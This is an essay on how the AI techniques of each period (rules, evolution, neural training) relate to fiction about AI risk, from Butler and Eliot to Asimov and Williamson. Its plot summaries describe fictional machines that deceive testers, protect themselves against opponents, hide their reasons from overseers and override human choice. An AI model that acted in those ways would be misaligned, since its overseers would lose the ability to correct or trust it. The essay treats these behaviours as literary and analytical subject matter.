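# How the AI technology of each period shapes fiction about AI risk

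## Three ways of building AI, and what a failure story contains

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as using language or planning ahead. People wrote stories about such machines causing harm before the machines existed. The English writer Samuel Butler raised the possibility in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, and twentieth-century science fiction made it familiar through robots, ships' computers and military networks. More recently, AI researchers and forecasters have written stories to show how a future they consider possible could unfold.

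Some machines in these stories follow rules, some belong to a rival species, and some have learned their behaviour from examples. Each kind has a counterpart in science or engineering, so an obvious explanation is that writers adopted what the researchers of their day believed. Checking this requires some knowledge of how the AI techniques work.

Zhang (2022), in *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, describes the history of AI as a contest between two technical paradigms, symbolic AI and connectionism. A technical paradigm is the approach to building intelligent machines that most researchers of a period take for granted. Symbolic AI applies explicit, human-written rules to symbols that stand for things. Its founders Allen Newell and Herbert Simon claimed that a system that manipulates symbols has everything general intelligence needs, and that nothing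 without such a system can have general intelligence (quoted in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, 2018). Connectionism builds neural networks, which are programs made of many weighted connections, loosely modelled on brain cells. Training adjusts those weights step by step so that the network's outputs score better on a chosen measure.

Two-camp histories like this one tend to leave out evolutionary computation, which finds programs by repeated copying, random variation and selection instead of having a person write them. It never dominated the field, but it belongs in the comparison because novelists liked it.

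### One spam filter, built three ways

Filtering spam is a small enough task to show how all three approaches work. The volunteers who developed SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, tried more than one of them in the same program.

Most programmers who try to filter spam start by writing rules. They notice that junk mail often begins "Dear Friend" or has a subject line in capitals, and they write a line of code for each pattern. Paul Graham did this for about six months. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) reports that a rule looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with only 1.2% false positives (innocent messages wrongly flagged). The last few per cent of spam proved very hard to catch, and stricter rules threw out more good mail. The programmer decides how such a filter behaves, so if it discards a letter from a friend, someone can find the line of code responsible.

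When a programmer gives a machine rules, any mistakes in those rules become part of its instructions. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM made this point in his section of *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which gave the field its name. He wrote that one expects a machine to follow its rules "slavishly", and that the programmer can be annoyed only at himself when slightly contradictory rules confuse it.

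SpamAssassin also has written rules, but each one adds or subtracts points, and a message with enough points counts as spam. In early versions, the developers set the points with a genetic algorithm, a common form of evolutionary computation. A program of this type starts with a population of random point lists, runs each list on mail that people have already sorted, and counts the mistakes. It drops the worst lists and copies the best, swapping some entries between them and changing others at random, and repeats this for many generations. The procedure in SpamAssassin's *Running the GA to generate scores* uses nine tenths of the mail to set the points and the rest to test whether they also work on other messages. People choose the mail and the measure of success, but the final list comes from selection and random changes rather than from a human author.

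In 2004 Henry Stern, a doctoral student at Dalhousie University, replaced the breeding with training. His program, which Stern (2004) documents in *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, is a perceptron, the simplest neural network, with a single artificial neuron. Every rule has a weight. The neuron adds up the weights of the rules that a message trips, plus a constant, to get a total f, and converts it into a number between 0 (innocent) and 1 (spam):

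y = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The correct answer t is 1 for spam and 0 for innocent mail. After each message the program computes an error signal,

E = y(1 − y)(t − y),

multiplies it by a learning rate (2 by default), divides by one more than the number of rules tripped, and adds the result to the weight of each of those rules.

Suppose that the constant and all the weights start at zero, and the first message is spam that triggers two rules, one for "click" and one for capitals. Then y is 0.5, E is 0.125, and both weights rise by about 0.083. The next message is innocent and triggers only the capitals rule. The weight for capitals falls by about 0.13, to just below zero, and the weight for "click" does not change. By default the program makes fifteen passes through the mail, adjusting the weights in this way. Stern reported that this took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with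 several hours for the genetic algorithm on high-end machines.

SpamAssassin is a modest example because people always wrote its rules and the algorithms set only the points. A more ambitious evolutionary system would also evolve the rules, and a modern neural network would learn its own clues from the raw text. Graham's second filter gives some idea of what learned clues look like, though it used word statistics rather than a neural network. It counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones. One of the best signs of spam was "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which Graham found to be as good an indicator as any pornographic term.

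People also kept a good deal of control over the SpamAssassin points. About seven volunteers sorted roughly a million messages by hand, according to SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, and the developers voted on the new points before adopting them. For version 3.2.0, they let the algorithm set the points for 590 rules and locked the points for 70 others. They also prevented it from giving negative points to any rule meant to catch spam. The developers explained that spammers would learn to trigger such a rule on purpose to make their mail look innocent. Points that fit the collected mail could therefore fail as soon as anyone used them. Several later stories about AI depend on the same difference between training cases and real use.

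In *Neurons spike back* (2018), the sociologists Cardon, Cointet and Mazières describe a change from machines that were given rules to machines that produce them. Designers of symbolic machines also wrote the goal into the program, whereas a learning machine gets its goal from outside, very often from labels that people have attached to data, such as whether an image contains a rhinoceros. A writer who imagines a rule-following machine will therefore look for the fault in its instructions, while one who imagines a trained machine can put the fault in the examples or in how somebody labeled them.

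### When each approach led

| Date | What happened | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | A summer workshop at Dartmouth College launches AI as a field | Mainly symbolic |
| Around 1980 | Expert systems, which hold specialists' knowledge as long lists of if–then rules, reach industry | Symbolic |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularise backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers | Neural networks |
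| Around 1990 | Artificial life, the study of programs that reproduce, compete and evolve inside a computer, takes shape as a field | Evolutionary |
| 2012 | A deep (many-layered) network beats its rivals in an image-recognition contest by about ten percentage points | Neural networks |
| 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3, a large language model: a large neural network trained to predict text | Neural networks |

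The table simplifies the history. The Dartmouth organisers listed "neuron nets" among their topics, and Marvin Minsky, later a leading critic of neural networks, proposed to work on machines that learn by trial and error. Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell built the first perceptron soon afterwards. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single-layer perceptron could not compute even "one or the other, but not both", and funding for neural networks mostly stopped. Forerunners of backpropagation appeared in 1970 and 1974.

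The shift from one approach to the next was uneven. Cardon and colleagues' citation counts show symbolic AI ahead from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s and neural networks ahead from the mid-1990s. Yet a computer-vision researcher they interviewed remembered networks as "a has-been field" until 2010. The SpamAssassin developers went back to their genetic algorithm for version 3.2.0 because the perceptron had "acted up". *Connectionism and symbolism* (2025), a notice from the Lille computing laboratory CRIStAL, reports renewed interest in symbolic methods for logic and arithmetic, where neural networks have limitations.

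A story's date is therefore not enough to show what kind of machine its author had in mind. A novelist in 1960 could have read about machines that learn, and one in 2000 could have drawn on any of the three approaches. The label "AI" is not enough either. Most of what is now called AI descends from cybernetics, the 1940s study of machines that correct themselves by feedback, but John McCarthy, who coined the label for the Dartmouth workshop, later said he had partly wanted some distance from that field.

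### Four questions for a failure story

A failure story, as the term is used here, is an account of how a machine comes to harm people. A reader can put four questions to any of them:

1. What is the machine?
2. Where do its aims come from?
3. What goes wrong?
4. Why does nobody stop it?

Even a spam filter can supply a small failure story. It might discard an urgent notice from a hospital because the notice is in bright red type. The filter is a learned one and has no notion of what a hospital is. Its aim, so far as it has one, came from sorted mail and a count of mistakes. Red type was a reliable sign of spam in the mail it learned from, but not in this new message.

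This resembles what researchers call misgeneralisation, in which training produces an aim that fits the training cases but differs from the intended one elsewhere. The fault could also have been misspecification, in which the stated goal is itself wrong. If the designers had counted losing a hospital letter as no worse than letting an advertisement through, the filter might have done exactly what they asked and still done harm.

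The fourth question is why nobody steps in. Graham noticed that false positives become more dangerous as filters improve, because users stop checking what the filter has caught. This explanation depends on users' habits, and it would be much the same for a filter with written rules. In fiction too, secrecy, haste or war is often what keeps people from switching the machine off. The engineering of a period might therefore shape a story's answers to the first three questions but not the fourth.

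### How a technique reaches a writer

Film-makers hire scientific advisers, and novelists read popular science. Some writers know the field first-hand. Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science while he wrote science fiction. Others learn about AI from the news, which may overstate what the machines can do. In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy had shown an early version of Rosenblatt's perceptron, and that the finished machine, due in about a year, would "perceive, recognize and identify its surroundings without human training or control". The machine Rosenblatt built had 400 photoelectric cells and classified simple images.

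Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar at the University of Cambridge, argues in the university's *From Homer to HAL* that fiction has influenced science as much as the reverse. Her colleague Kanta Dihal mentions a US Navy report that refers to Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which he invented for his stories. A novel may therefore resemble a research programme simply because the researchers had read the novel.

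Plots also have sources unrelated to computing. Homer gave the god Hephaestus handmaidens made of gold, and the bronze giant Talos guards Crete in a Greek epic of the third century BCE. When Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* (1920), a play in which artificial workers rise against their masters, there were no electronic computers to copy, but he could draw on the labour politics of his time. Plots can also come from genre habit, such as the expectation that a created being will turn on its maker, which Asimov complained of as the "Frankenstein complex". Dihal points out that if Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story, so readers should expect safeguards in fiction to fail whatever the technology.

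Because there are so many other possible explanations, a resemblance between a story and the AI of its day is weak evidence that the technology shaped the story. A documented source, such as a letter, an interview, an acknowledgement, or an adviser's name in the credits, is better evidence because it shows that the writer knew the idea, though the plot may still have come from somewhere else.

The plot can also provide evidence if it depends on the technique rather than just naming it. A reader can test this by replacing the technique with another and checking whether the story still works. If a film calls a killer robot's brain a neural network, but a robot running on written rules would kill the same people for the same reasons, the plot doesn't depend on the network. A story in which a machine acquires a harmful aim because its training examples all came from one kind of situation would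 need a different cause of disaster if the machine ran on written rules.

The swap can mislead when an older plot has the same structure. Stories about badly worded wishes granted to the letter are much older than computer programming, so a plot about a machine that follows a badly worded goal to the letter may not come from engineering, even if it closely matches misspecification. Only a documented source can show that the writer took such a plot from engineering.

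## Samuel Butler and George Eliot: machines as a rival species

Samuel Butler was farming sheep in the mountains of New Zealand's South Island when he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). He first responded with a dialogue about the theory, later collected in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). On 13 June 1863, the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". In it, Butler argued that people were already building the creature that would succeed them as ruler of the earth.

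Butler recalled in his *Preface to the Revised Edition* (1901) that he expanded the letter in 1865 for a London paper, the Reasoner, and again for *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country hidden behind a mountain range. In the novel, an Erewhonian professor makes the argument over three chapters, "The Book of the Machines". His warning alarms the country so much that it fights a civil war and destroys every invention of the previous 271 years.

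### How the machines come out on top

Butler writes that all machines descend from the lever, and he uses the huge steamship Great Eastern to show how far they have developed. He regrets that he knows too little to sort machines into genera and species. He also finds rudimentary organs in them, the useless leftovers that Darwin had treated as evidence of descent. His example is the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which once kept the hot bowl from marking the table. Machines can also die out, and Butler thinks watches may one day replace clocks entirely.

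This part of the argument is Darwin's, though Butler was not quite the first to apply it to technology. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, names the American botanist Asa Gray as perhaps the first, because he compared biological and technological evolution in 1860.

Butler next applies selection to machines. In Darwin's theory, individuals vary, and those that suit their surroundings leave more offspring. Butler says that among machines, usefulness to man has taken the place of natural selection, because people keep and copy the machines that serve them well and abandon the rest. His argument is closer to Darwin's opening chapter, on pigeon fanciers and other breeders, than to Darwin's account of the struggle for life in the wild.

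Selection alone would not put machines in charge, since pigeons do not rule the people who breed them. Butler's argument needed two more steps, and he found both in Victorian industry. First, engineers kept giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power". "Self-acting" was an ordinary trade term for equipment that ran without being worked by hand, such as the self-acting mule that spun cotton. Butler expected this power to do for machines what intellect had done for people.

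The last step in the argument is that people come to depend on machines. Butler saw more people every day spending their working lives tending them. The professor in *Erewhon* goes further, writing that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master" and claiming that if every machine vanished at once, including knives and clothes, humanity would be extinct in six weeks. He says people don't cut back because those who use machinery wherever it is profitable do better than those who don't.

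In the letter, Butler imagines future machines as perfectly calm, with no ambition and no unmet wants. They come to dominate humans without seeking power, only because people keep buying new machines, and each purchase is sensible. Eventually humans are to machines what horses and dogs are to humans now. Butler expects the machines to treat humans kindly, because they would still need people to feed them, mend them and above all breed them.

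The argument is weakest on what "supremacy" means. People would starve without wheat, but nobody thinks wheat rules them. Butler seems to judge supremacy by whose needs people spend their working hours meeting, and by that test a stoker who shovels coal all night serves the engine. Butler's 1863 letter leaves out owners, though the stoker also serves the engine's owner, who takes the profit and could have the fire put out.

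### Machines as extra limbs

Two years later, Butler added the machines' owners to his argument. In *Lucubratio Ebria*, printed in The Press on 29 July 1865, he pretended to be correcting a stranger who had made "a mistake" by treating machines as living things and expecting their triumph. He argued that a machine is an extra limb. In his account, some ancestor of ours picked up a stick, learned to walk upright with it and later found that it made a good lever. He described a modern Englishman as keeping part of his memory in a pocket-book and growing an umbrella when it rains, and a railway train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

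On this view, the important division is between people. A rich man who can attach a steamship to himself is a more highly organised creature than a poor man who can't, and Butler declares the Rothschild banking family the most astonishing organisms the world has yet seen. He is joking, but the joke implies that the machines' power belongs to whoever can afford them. His earlier letter had not addressed who holds that power.

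Butler also relies on natural selection in this article. He argues that our ancestors added the plough, the ship and the printing press to their bodies, that selection preserved these new limbs, and that the societies that had them changed. He had published the enlarged rival-species essay in London four weeks earlier, as "The Mechanical Creation". In the two pieces, he used Darwin's theory to reach opposite conclusions about machines. The theory gave him a way to describe machines, but it can't have determined what he concluded about them.

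Butler used both ideas in *Erewhon*, where a second writer argues that machines are limbs but fails to save them. Butler seems to have sympathized with the second writer. In the 1901 preface, he said that this view had led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*. He believed that theory was "quite sound", but made no such claim about the machine takeover.

### Whether Butler was mocking Darwin

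Some reviewers of *Erewhon* thought the machine chapters were meant to ridicule Darwin by showing that evolution led to an absurd conclusion, that steam engines would inherit the earth. This upset Butler, who wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872 that the machine takeover was an "obviously absurd theory" he had first developed "for mere fun". He said he had put it in the novel to show how easily a clever writer can make an absurd claim plausible by straying from scientific method.

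Samuel Butler's intended target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), by Bishop Joseph Butler. The editors of the letter explain that Joseph Butler compared God's government in the Bible with the principles visible in nature to argue that God had created both. Samuel Butler's professor reasons in a similar way from animals to engines. In the *Preface to Second Edition*, also of 1872, Samuel Butler repeated that he had not meant to laugh at Darwin. He hinted at a book that contained the "specious misuse of analogy" but would not name it. He told Darwin in a letter of 30 May that the new preface would clear him of "having intended no villainy by the machines".

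Butler had some reason to be tactful, since he visited Darwin eight days after sending the first of these letters, but his account fits the rest of the record. He had already argued against the takeover in print, and the 1863 letter ends by mock-solemnly offering the whole subject to the members of the Philosophical Society. The joke isn't always obvious in the novel, though. Monti, in *Automated Futures in Early English Science Fiction*, points to passages that mix satire with foreboding, such as the professor's question about how many people spend their whole lives tending machines night and day.

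### Eliot's unconscious machines

George Eliot, the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, imagined a worse outcome in *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879), the second-to-last chapter of her book *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. In the chapter, two friends argue about machinery. Trost, whose name is German for "consolation", promises that it will soon do all the unpleasant work and leave people free for higher things. Theophrastus, the narrator, fears that it will put the whole human race out of work.

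Eliot's narrator begins to fear machines after watching a real one at the Bank of England weigh gold sovereigns one at a time and send each to the left or right. He has also heard of "a machine for drawing the right conclusion", and supposes that someone will improve it until it finds true premises as well. Eliot may have had in mind the logician William Stanley Jevons, who in 1870 showed the Royal Society a machine with a keyboard that derived conclusions from premises.

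Trost replies that machines are our slaves and extensions of our bodies, which is roughly what Butler had said in 1865. "When we cease, they cease," Trost says. Theophrastus uses Trost's own optimism against him, asking why machines that need less tending as they improve shouldn't end up needing none. He argues that inventions always do more than their inventors foresaw, and that one day, by design or by accident, there will be a machine that finds its own materials, repairs itself and reproduces by splitting or budding.

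Meanwhile, humans decline because they have less and less to do. Most of them become "pale, pulpy, and cretinous", while the few clever ones wear out their nerves trying to follow what the machines are doing. By the time the machines can reproduce, hardly anyone is fit to compete with them, and humans die out through natural selection.

Butler and Eliot therefore disagree about whether people survive, because their machines reproduce differently. Butler's machines can't breed without human help, so they have a reason to keep humans alive. He allowed that this might change, and noted that machines already helped to make other machines. In *Erewhon* the professor compares the arrangement to red clover, which has a reproductive system even though it can't set seed without the bumblebee. Eliot imagines machines that come to feed, repair and copy themselves. They would then have no use for people,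 and so would lack the only reason Butler gave for expecting them to treat people kindly.

Eliot also differs from Butler on consciousness. Butler's professor argues that machines may become conscious in time, even if they have little consciousness now, because molluscs have little too and far more conscious animals came after them. Eliot's Theophrastus thinks machines won't need consciousness. He pictures a parliament of machines in which one honourable member adjusts the national budget by sending an electric current through another, without animosity. Such machines would do everything that language and reasoning now do, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence".

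One source of this idea was the biologist T. H. Huxley, who argued in 1874 that animals are conscious automata whose consciousness affects their bodies no more than a steam whistle affects the working of a locomotive. George Henry Lewes, Eliot's partner, wrote against the theory in 1877, so she would have known it well. The chapter ends with a Darwinian contest, but its picture of the winners owes at least as much to other sciences, including chemistry and geology. The critic Ian Duncan, whom Small (2020) cites in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the vision less to Darwin than to an older hypothesis that life is continuous, at the level of molecules, with the formation of minerals.

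Eliot's title comes from Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871), about a superior people living underground. Her chapter is closer in content to *Erewhon*, but the similarity doesn't prove that she took the idea from Butler. Reviewers had made a similar assumption about Butler, attributing *Erewhon* to the success of *The Coming Race*. He explained in his second preface that he had finished all but about twenty pages before he saw even an advertisement for Bulwer-Lytton's book, and admitted that the similarities surprised him.

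### What Eliot foresaw

Small, a literary scholar at Oxford, argues that Eliot anticipated how people would argue about intelligent machines much more than she anticipated the machines themselves. The technology in the chapter already existed. The Bank of England's "Automaton" had been in development since 1842 and in regular use since 1866.

Small compares the chapter with the historian Aaron Benanav's description of present-day writing about automation. Benanav finds that these writers point to workers already losing their jobs, then treat modest machines as a sign that almost all work will soon be automated. Theophrastus does both, and he goes straight from a device that weighs coins to one that discovers truths. Benanav also describes a split between people who expect liberation from toil and people who expect a nightmare, and Eliot gives each side a speaker.

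Small reads Eliot as agreeing with neither Trost nor Theophrastus. Trost's example of the higher life is a population that presses a brass button to clean London and then contemplates the origins of epic poetry. Theophrastus can't describe the process of "fission or budding", but he concludes that it "must" drive humans out. When Trost demands to know whose premises these are, Theophrastus admits that nobody really holds them. Small takes the chapter as a parody of writing about the future, and she rejects another critic's suggestion that Eliot might have welcomed the end of humanity.

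The text supports her on the satire, but the argument may still have merit, because an author can make fun of a speaker who has noticed a real difficulty. Trost insists that machines will always need some attention, then loses his temper without explaining why this must be true of machines that need less and less.

### The four questions

| Question | Butler's takeover (1863 and 1872) | Eliot (1879) |
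|---|---|---|
| What is the machine? | All machinery, seen as a family of evolving species | Machines that repair and copy themselves and reason without consciousness |
| Where do its aims come from? | It needs none; people keep and copy whatever is useful to them | It has none; the forms that persist best survive |
| What goes wrong? | People become dependent and end up as domestic animals | People decline from lack of use, and self-sufficient machines replace them |
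| Why does nobody stop it? | Every user gains from the next machine; in *Erewhon* people do stop it, violently | People welcome the help, and are too feeble to resist by the time it matters |

Butler and Eliot both describe a population of machines changing over generations. This evolution happens in workshops and markets, whereas later novelists would put it inside a computer. Nobody in either story writes a program, states a goal for the machines or trains them, so the harm can't come from misspecification or misgeneralisation.

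Butler and Eliot could have drawn much of this from industry without Darwin. Monti places both in the "Machinery Question", the long public argument in England over machines that replaced workers. In notebooks of 1857–58, before the *Origin* appeared, Karl Marx had already described factory machinery as a "mighty organism" confronting the individual worker. Butler can't have copied this, because the notebooks were still unpublished when Butler died. Without evolution, Butler's story would keep human dependence on machines and most of its plot, but lose the idea of a successor species. Eliot's story would lose more, since her machines have to reproduce and compete before they can do without us.

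The question of why nobody stops the machines has the least to do with biology. In the 1863 letter, Butler calls for the immediate destruction of every machine. He says that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the objection proves our servitude has already begun. This is funny but weak as an argument, because by the same reasoning anything people would rather not give up would be their master. The professor's point about competition is more serious. A single farmer or factory owner who gives up machinery loses money and leaves everyone else's machines running, so the Erewhonians could only give up machines together, by force.

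### Turing and Wiener read Butler

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, applied Butler's idea to computers in a talk of about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He predicted that machines would one day take over, and cited *Erewhon* for the idea. Turing thought that machines, once they could think at all, would soon outstrip our feeble powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Unlike Butler, he did not base his argument on human dependence on machines.

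Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, cited Butler in the journal *Science* in 1960. He worried about machines that learn from experience and so behave in ways their designers can't predict. He wrote that as such machines improved, "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler" came nearer, although Butler himself had told Darwin that the whole idea was absurd.

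## Asimov's robots: when built-in rules conflict

Isaac Asimov began his first robot story, "Robbie", on 10 June 1939, when he was nineteen. In his 1982 collection *The Complete Robot*, he recalled that most of the robot stories he had read as a teenager were about menacing robots, and a few were about lovable robots mistreated by cruel humans. He meant "Robbie", about a robot nursemaid, to be a sad story of the second kind, but as he wrote it he began to think of robots as "industrial products built by matter-of-fact engineers". Engineers would give such a product safety features, so it would not be a menace.

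Asimov was also bored with the plot in which a robot destroys its maker, which he blamed on the influence of *Frankenstein* and of Rossum, the manufacturer in *R.U.R.* In an introduction to his 1964 collection *The Rest of the Robots*, quoted on a University of Michigan web page, he wrote that he "resented the purely faustian interpretation of science", the idea that people who seek knowledge bring ruin on themselves. Roger Clarke quotes more of this explanation, in which Asimov says that knowledge has dangers but that retreating from it is no answer. Clarke also points out that other writers had imagined safe, well-engineered robots before Asimov did.

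Asimov's best-known safety feature is the Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, spelled them out for the first time. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

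### The robot that ran in circles

In "Runaround", the engineers Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan have come to Mercury to see whether a mining station can reopen. The photocells that protect the station from the sun are failing, and the men need selenium to repair them. Donovan sends Speedy, an advanced new robot, to a pool of selenium seventeen miles away. When the robot hasn't returned after five hours, Donovan tracks it by radio and finds it circling the pool. When the men get close, Speedy sings scraps of Gilbert and Sullivan and invites them to play a game.

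Powell works out the cause from the laws, explaining that each one acts through a "potential" in the robot's brain, like a push of a certain strength. Danger sets up a potential that turns the robot back, and an order normally sets up a stronger one that sends it forward. But Speedy cost as much as a battleship, so the manufacturer had strengthened the robot's drive to protect itself. Donovan had also given the order casually. He said they needed some selenium and told Speedy where to get it, but did not say that their lives depended on it.

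The danger is volcanic carbon monoxide near the pool, which corrodes iron. Speedy's urge to retreat grows as he gets closer, until it exactly cancels the weak order.

Asimov gives no figures, so the numbers here are invented as an illustration. Suppose that the casual order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a strength of 20 at any distance. The danger starts six miles from the pool, and the push away from it grows by 10 with each mile that Speedy comes closer. At d miles from the pool, the push is 10 × (6 − d). The two balance when

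10 × (6 − d) = 20,

which gives d = 4. At five miles the push is only 10, so Speedy goes forward. At three miles it is 30, so Speedy backs away. Wherever the robot starts, it ends up four miles from the pool.

| Situation | Pull of the order | Push of the danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedy as Donovan sent it | 20 | 10 × (6 − d) | Stuck 4 miles out |
| Same order, weaker self-protection | 20 | 3 × (6 − d), at most 18 | Reaches the pool |
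| Same robot, urgent order | 70 | 10 × (6 − d), at most 60 | Reaches the pool |
| Same robot and order, extra gas | 20 | 10 × (6 − d) + 10 | Stuck 5 miles out until the gas clears |

With these numbers, Speedy gets stuck only because the manufacturer strengthened one law and Donovan gave a weak order. Both decisions were reasonable, since a company would want to protect an expensive machine and Donovan thought he was sending Speedy on a routine errand.

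The men can't fetch the selenium themselves, because their suits protect them from the sun for only about twenty minutes. Donovan suggests making more carbon monoxide to drive Speedy out of its circle. Oxalic acid gives off the gas when heated, so they have two old robots throw jars of it onto the ground behind Speedy. Speedy backs away, then drifts towards the pool again, and Powell realises they have only moved the point of balance.

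Powell then uses the First Law. He walks into the sunlight until he is too far out to return on his own, and calls to Speedy that he is dying. In the illustration, this might add a pull of 1,000 towards Powell, which far outweighs the two balanced pulls of 20. Speedy recovers and carries him into the shade. The old robot that Powell had been riding also comes to rescue him, although he orders it to stay away and its makers had forbidden it to move without a rider. Afterwards Donovan sends Speedy to another pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and it returns in 42 minutes.

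### Half a law

*I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950) collects nine of Asimov's robot stories and links them through the memories of Susan Calvin, a "robopsychologist" at the company that makes the robots. In one, "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the designers deliberately weaken the First Law.

Scientists at a secret base in the asteroids have to work briefly in gamma radiation, at levels that are safe for half an hour. Ordinary robots keep running in to drag them out, and stronger fields destroy the robots' brains. When the scientists argue, the robots reply that a man might forget the time and stay for an hour. The government therefore orders a few robots with only half of the First Law. They may not harm a human being, but they don't have to prevent harm.

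Calvin sees the flaw at once. One of these robots could drop a heavy weight over someone, knowing that it was fast enough to catch the weight. Letting go would not break the law, because the person would not yet be in real danger. The robot could then decide not to catch the weight, because the shortened law permits it to do nothing.

The emergency begins when a tired physicist swears at one of the modified robots, Nestor 10, and tells it to "go lose yourself". It obeys by hiding among 62 ordinary robots of the same model. Calvin tries to find it by dropping a weight towards a man, expecting that only the ordinary robots will have to save him, but Nestor 10 copies them. She then repeats the test after telling the robots that deadly electric cables lie between them and the man. None of them moves, because Nestor 10 has persuaded the others that a robot destroyed on the way can't save anyone.

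For the last test, Calvin sits under the weight herself. She warns the robots that lethal gamma rays lie between them and her, but fills the space with harmless infrared. Staff at the base have taught Nestor 10 enough physics to tell the difference, so it starts forward before remembering that the ordinary robots can't tell. When Calvin calls it out, it tries to attack her. The physicist destroys it with real gamma rays.

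Calvin had wanted to destroy all 63 robots on the first day, but her colleague Peter Bogert objected that they cost $30,000 each. The company had also kept secret from her that it was making modified robots. Money and secrecy therefore delay the effort to stop Nestor 10, and they would do so with a machine of any design.

The laws don't explain everything about Nestor 10. Calvin believes that robots, being stronger and in some ways cleverer than people, resent taking orders from them. No engineer designed this resentment, and she thinks only the First Law keeps it in check. Bogert teases her about her "Frankenstein Complex", and he has a point, since her theory brings back some of the old plot that Asimov said he was tired of.

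### A law for all humanity

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four giant computers called the Machines manage the world's economy under the First Law. Small things have started to go wrong. The steel industry has overproduced by 20,000 tons, and a canal in Mexico is two months late. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful people who oppose the Machines, are ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them.

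Calvin thinks the Machines are causing the trouble deliberately. She argues that because they work for everyone, they apply the First Law to humanity as a whole. Economic disruption harms humanity, and losing the Machines would cause more of it than anything else. The First Law therefore requires the Machines to protect themselves, even though self-preservation ranks last in the Three Laws. They are doing so by easing their opponents out of important jobs.

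Calvin thinks ignoring the Machines wouldn't help, because they would learn how far each manager tends to depart from their instructions and adjust the instructions to allow for it. The Machines also withhold their reasons. When Byerley's staff ask one about the steel, it replies that the matter "admits of no explanation". Calvin takes this to mean that an explanation would hurt people by making them unhappy.

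Whether this is a failure depends on who is judging. The Machines do their opponents little harm. For example, one man loses his factory and becomes an engineer in a rival plant. But humanity has lost control of its future, which Byerley finds horrible and Calvin thinks may be wonderful.

Calvin admits that she is guessing, and her theory would be very hard to disprove. If the Machines can plan around disobedience and hide their reasons, almost any mistake could be part of the plan. The engineers can't check by examining the Machines either. They had used one artificial brain to help design a more complicated one, and repeated this for ten steps, until no human could understand the result.

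### Williamson's perfect servants

Astounding Science Fiction published Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" in July 1947, four months after "Little Lost Robot". Its robots, the humanoids, come from another planet and wear name plates with the slogan "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". Underhill, who sells clumsier robots, finds that a humanoid showroom has appeared on a vacant lot. The salesman, itself a humanoid, offers Underhill's wife a free trial and suggests that Underhill discuss closing his business.

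The humanoids keep the promise on their name plates. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* notes that people under their care may do nothing dangerous, exciting or new. Anyone who won't accept this gets brain surgery, which, according to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, removes both the urge to rebel and the memory of rebelling.

Troynovant argues that the slogan of Williamson's humanoids makes the same basic points as Asimov's laws. This seems right about protection. The First Law also tells robots to prevent harm, and it sets no limit on how small or unlikely the harm may be. At Asimov's asteroid base, robots pull people out of harmless radiation because something might go wrong. Williamson's humanoids apply the same reasoning to all of life. The scientists in "Little Lost Robot" solve their problem by removing the duty to protect, but one of the modified robots, Nestor 10, becomes dangerous.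 Neither story contains a wording that would make robots protect people without smothering them.

Williamson's plot is a clear case of misspecification. Speedy gets stuck between two laws, whereas the humanoids do exactly what their slogan promises, like a spirit granting a wish literally. The slogan mentions safety but leaves out everything else people want. The humanoids are also hard to stop because they are offered as a bargain. Like Butler's machines, they gain power through sensible purchases, but they also have their own sales force.

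In an appreciation for the Prometheus Hall of Fame, William H. Stoddard treats Williamson's story as part of a dialogue in which science fiction writers comment on each other's work. He notes that readers already knew about benevolent robots by 1947. Williamson could therefore have found his subject in other people's stories without following any research into machine intelligence.

### Did Asimov anticipate symbolic AI?

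Asimov can't have taken the Three Laws from symbolic AI researchers, because he began "Robbie" seventeen years before the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and published "Runaround" fourteen years before it. He could still have anticipated their approach, since the Laws, like symbolic AI, consist of explicit rules that people wrote for a machine.

"Runaround" is poor evidence that he did. Speedy is caught between obeying an order and protecting itself. Vanderbilt University Libraries' exhibition note *Runaround* describes this as a "logic loop" between protecting human life and protecting itself, which gets the conflict wrong, and logic alone would not produce it. The Third Law gives way to the Second, so a robot that applied the rules strictly in order would walk to the pool and let the gas corrode it. Speedy gets stuck because its brain turns the ranking into pushes of different strengths, and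 a strong push from a lower law can match a weak one from a higher law.

This balance of forces is closer to cybernetics, with its self-correcting machines, than to logic. Speedy's brain keeps the robot at a steady distance from the pool much as a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature. But the balance doesn't explain why Speedy keeps running. Powell attributes the odd behaviour to the strain on its brain. Asimov knew of cybernetics by 1950, when he wrote that Calvin had studied it in graduate school.

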